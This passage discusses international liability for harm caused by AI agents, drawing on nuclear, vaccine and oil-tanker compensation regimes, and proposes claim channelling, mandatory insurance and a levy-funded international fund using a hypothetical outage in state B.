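Tran looks at nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental harm for principles that could apply to AI. She identifies four: strict liability, compensation funds, pooled risk, and *channelling*, which means directing all claims to one party, as the nuclear treaties do. She does not design an institution, because she thinks competition between states over AI makes a binding agreement unlikely. She also asks why the public should underwrite private companies' risks when AI may not offer the clear public benefit that vaccines do.

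The usual objection to the analogies with satellites and reactors is that AI agents are more numerous, unlicensed and much harder to trace. Governments license and register satellites and reactors, and debris or fallout can normally be traced to its owner.

The objection is weaker for the largest labs, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they have the money to insure themselves. A treaty could channel claims to the company running the agent, require insurance, and guarantee victims a court whose judgments every member enforces. The labs might accept this in exchange for a cap on their liability, as the nuclear industry did. The treaty would have to cover lost trade expressly, or B's businesses would again have to absorb their 25 million euros in losses.

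The objection holds when an unknown person runs a downloaded model, because the victim has nobody to claim compensation from. The rules for oil tankers are a better precedent here than those for reactors. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill of 1967, states made shipowners strictly liable and set up an international fund, financed by companies that receive oil shipped by sea. The fund can pay even when nobody identifies the ship, as long as the victim proves that the oil came from one. A fund for AI could work similarly, with a levy on the companies that sell the most computing power or the most capable models. B would still have to prove that an AI agent caused the outage, which is difficult, but it would not have to establish whose agent it was.
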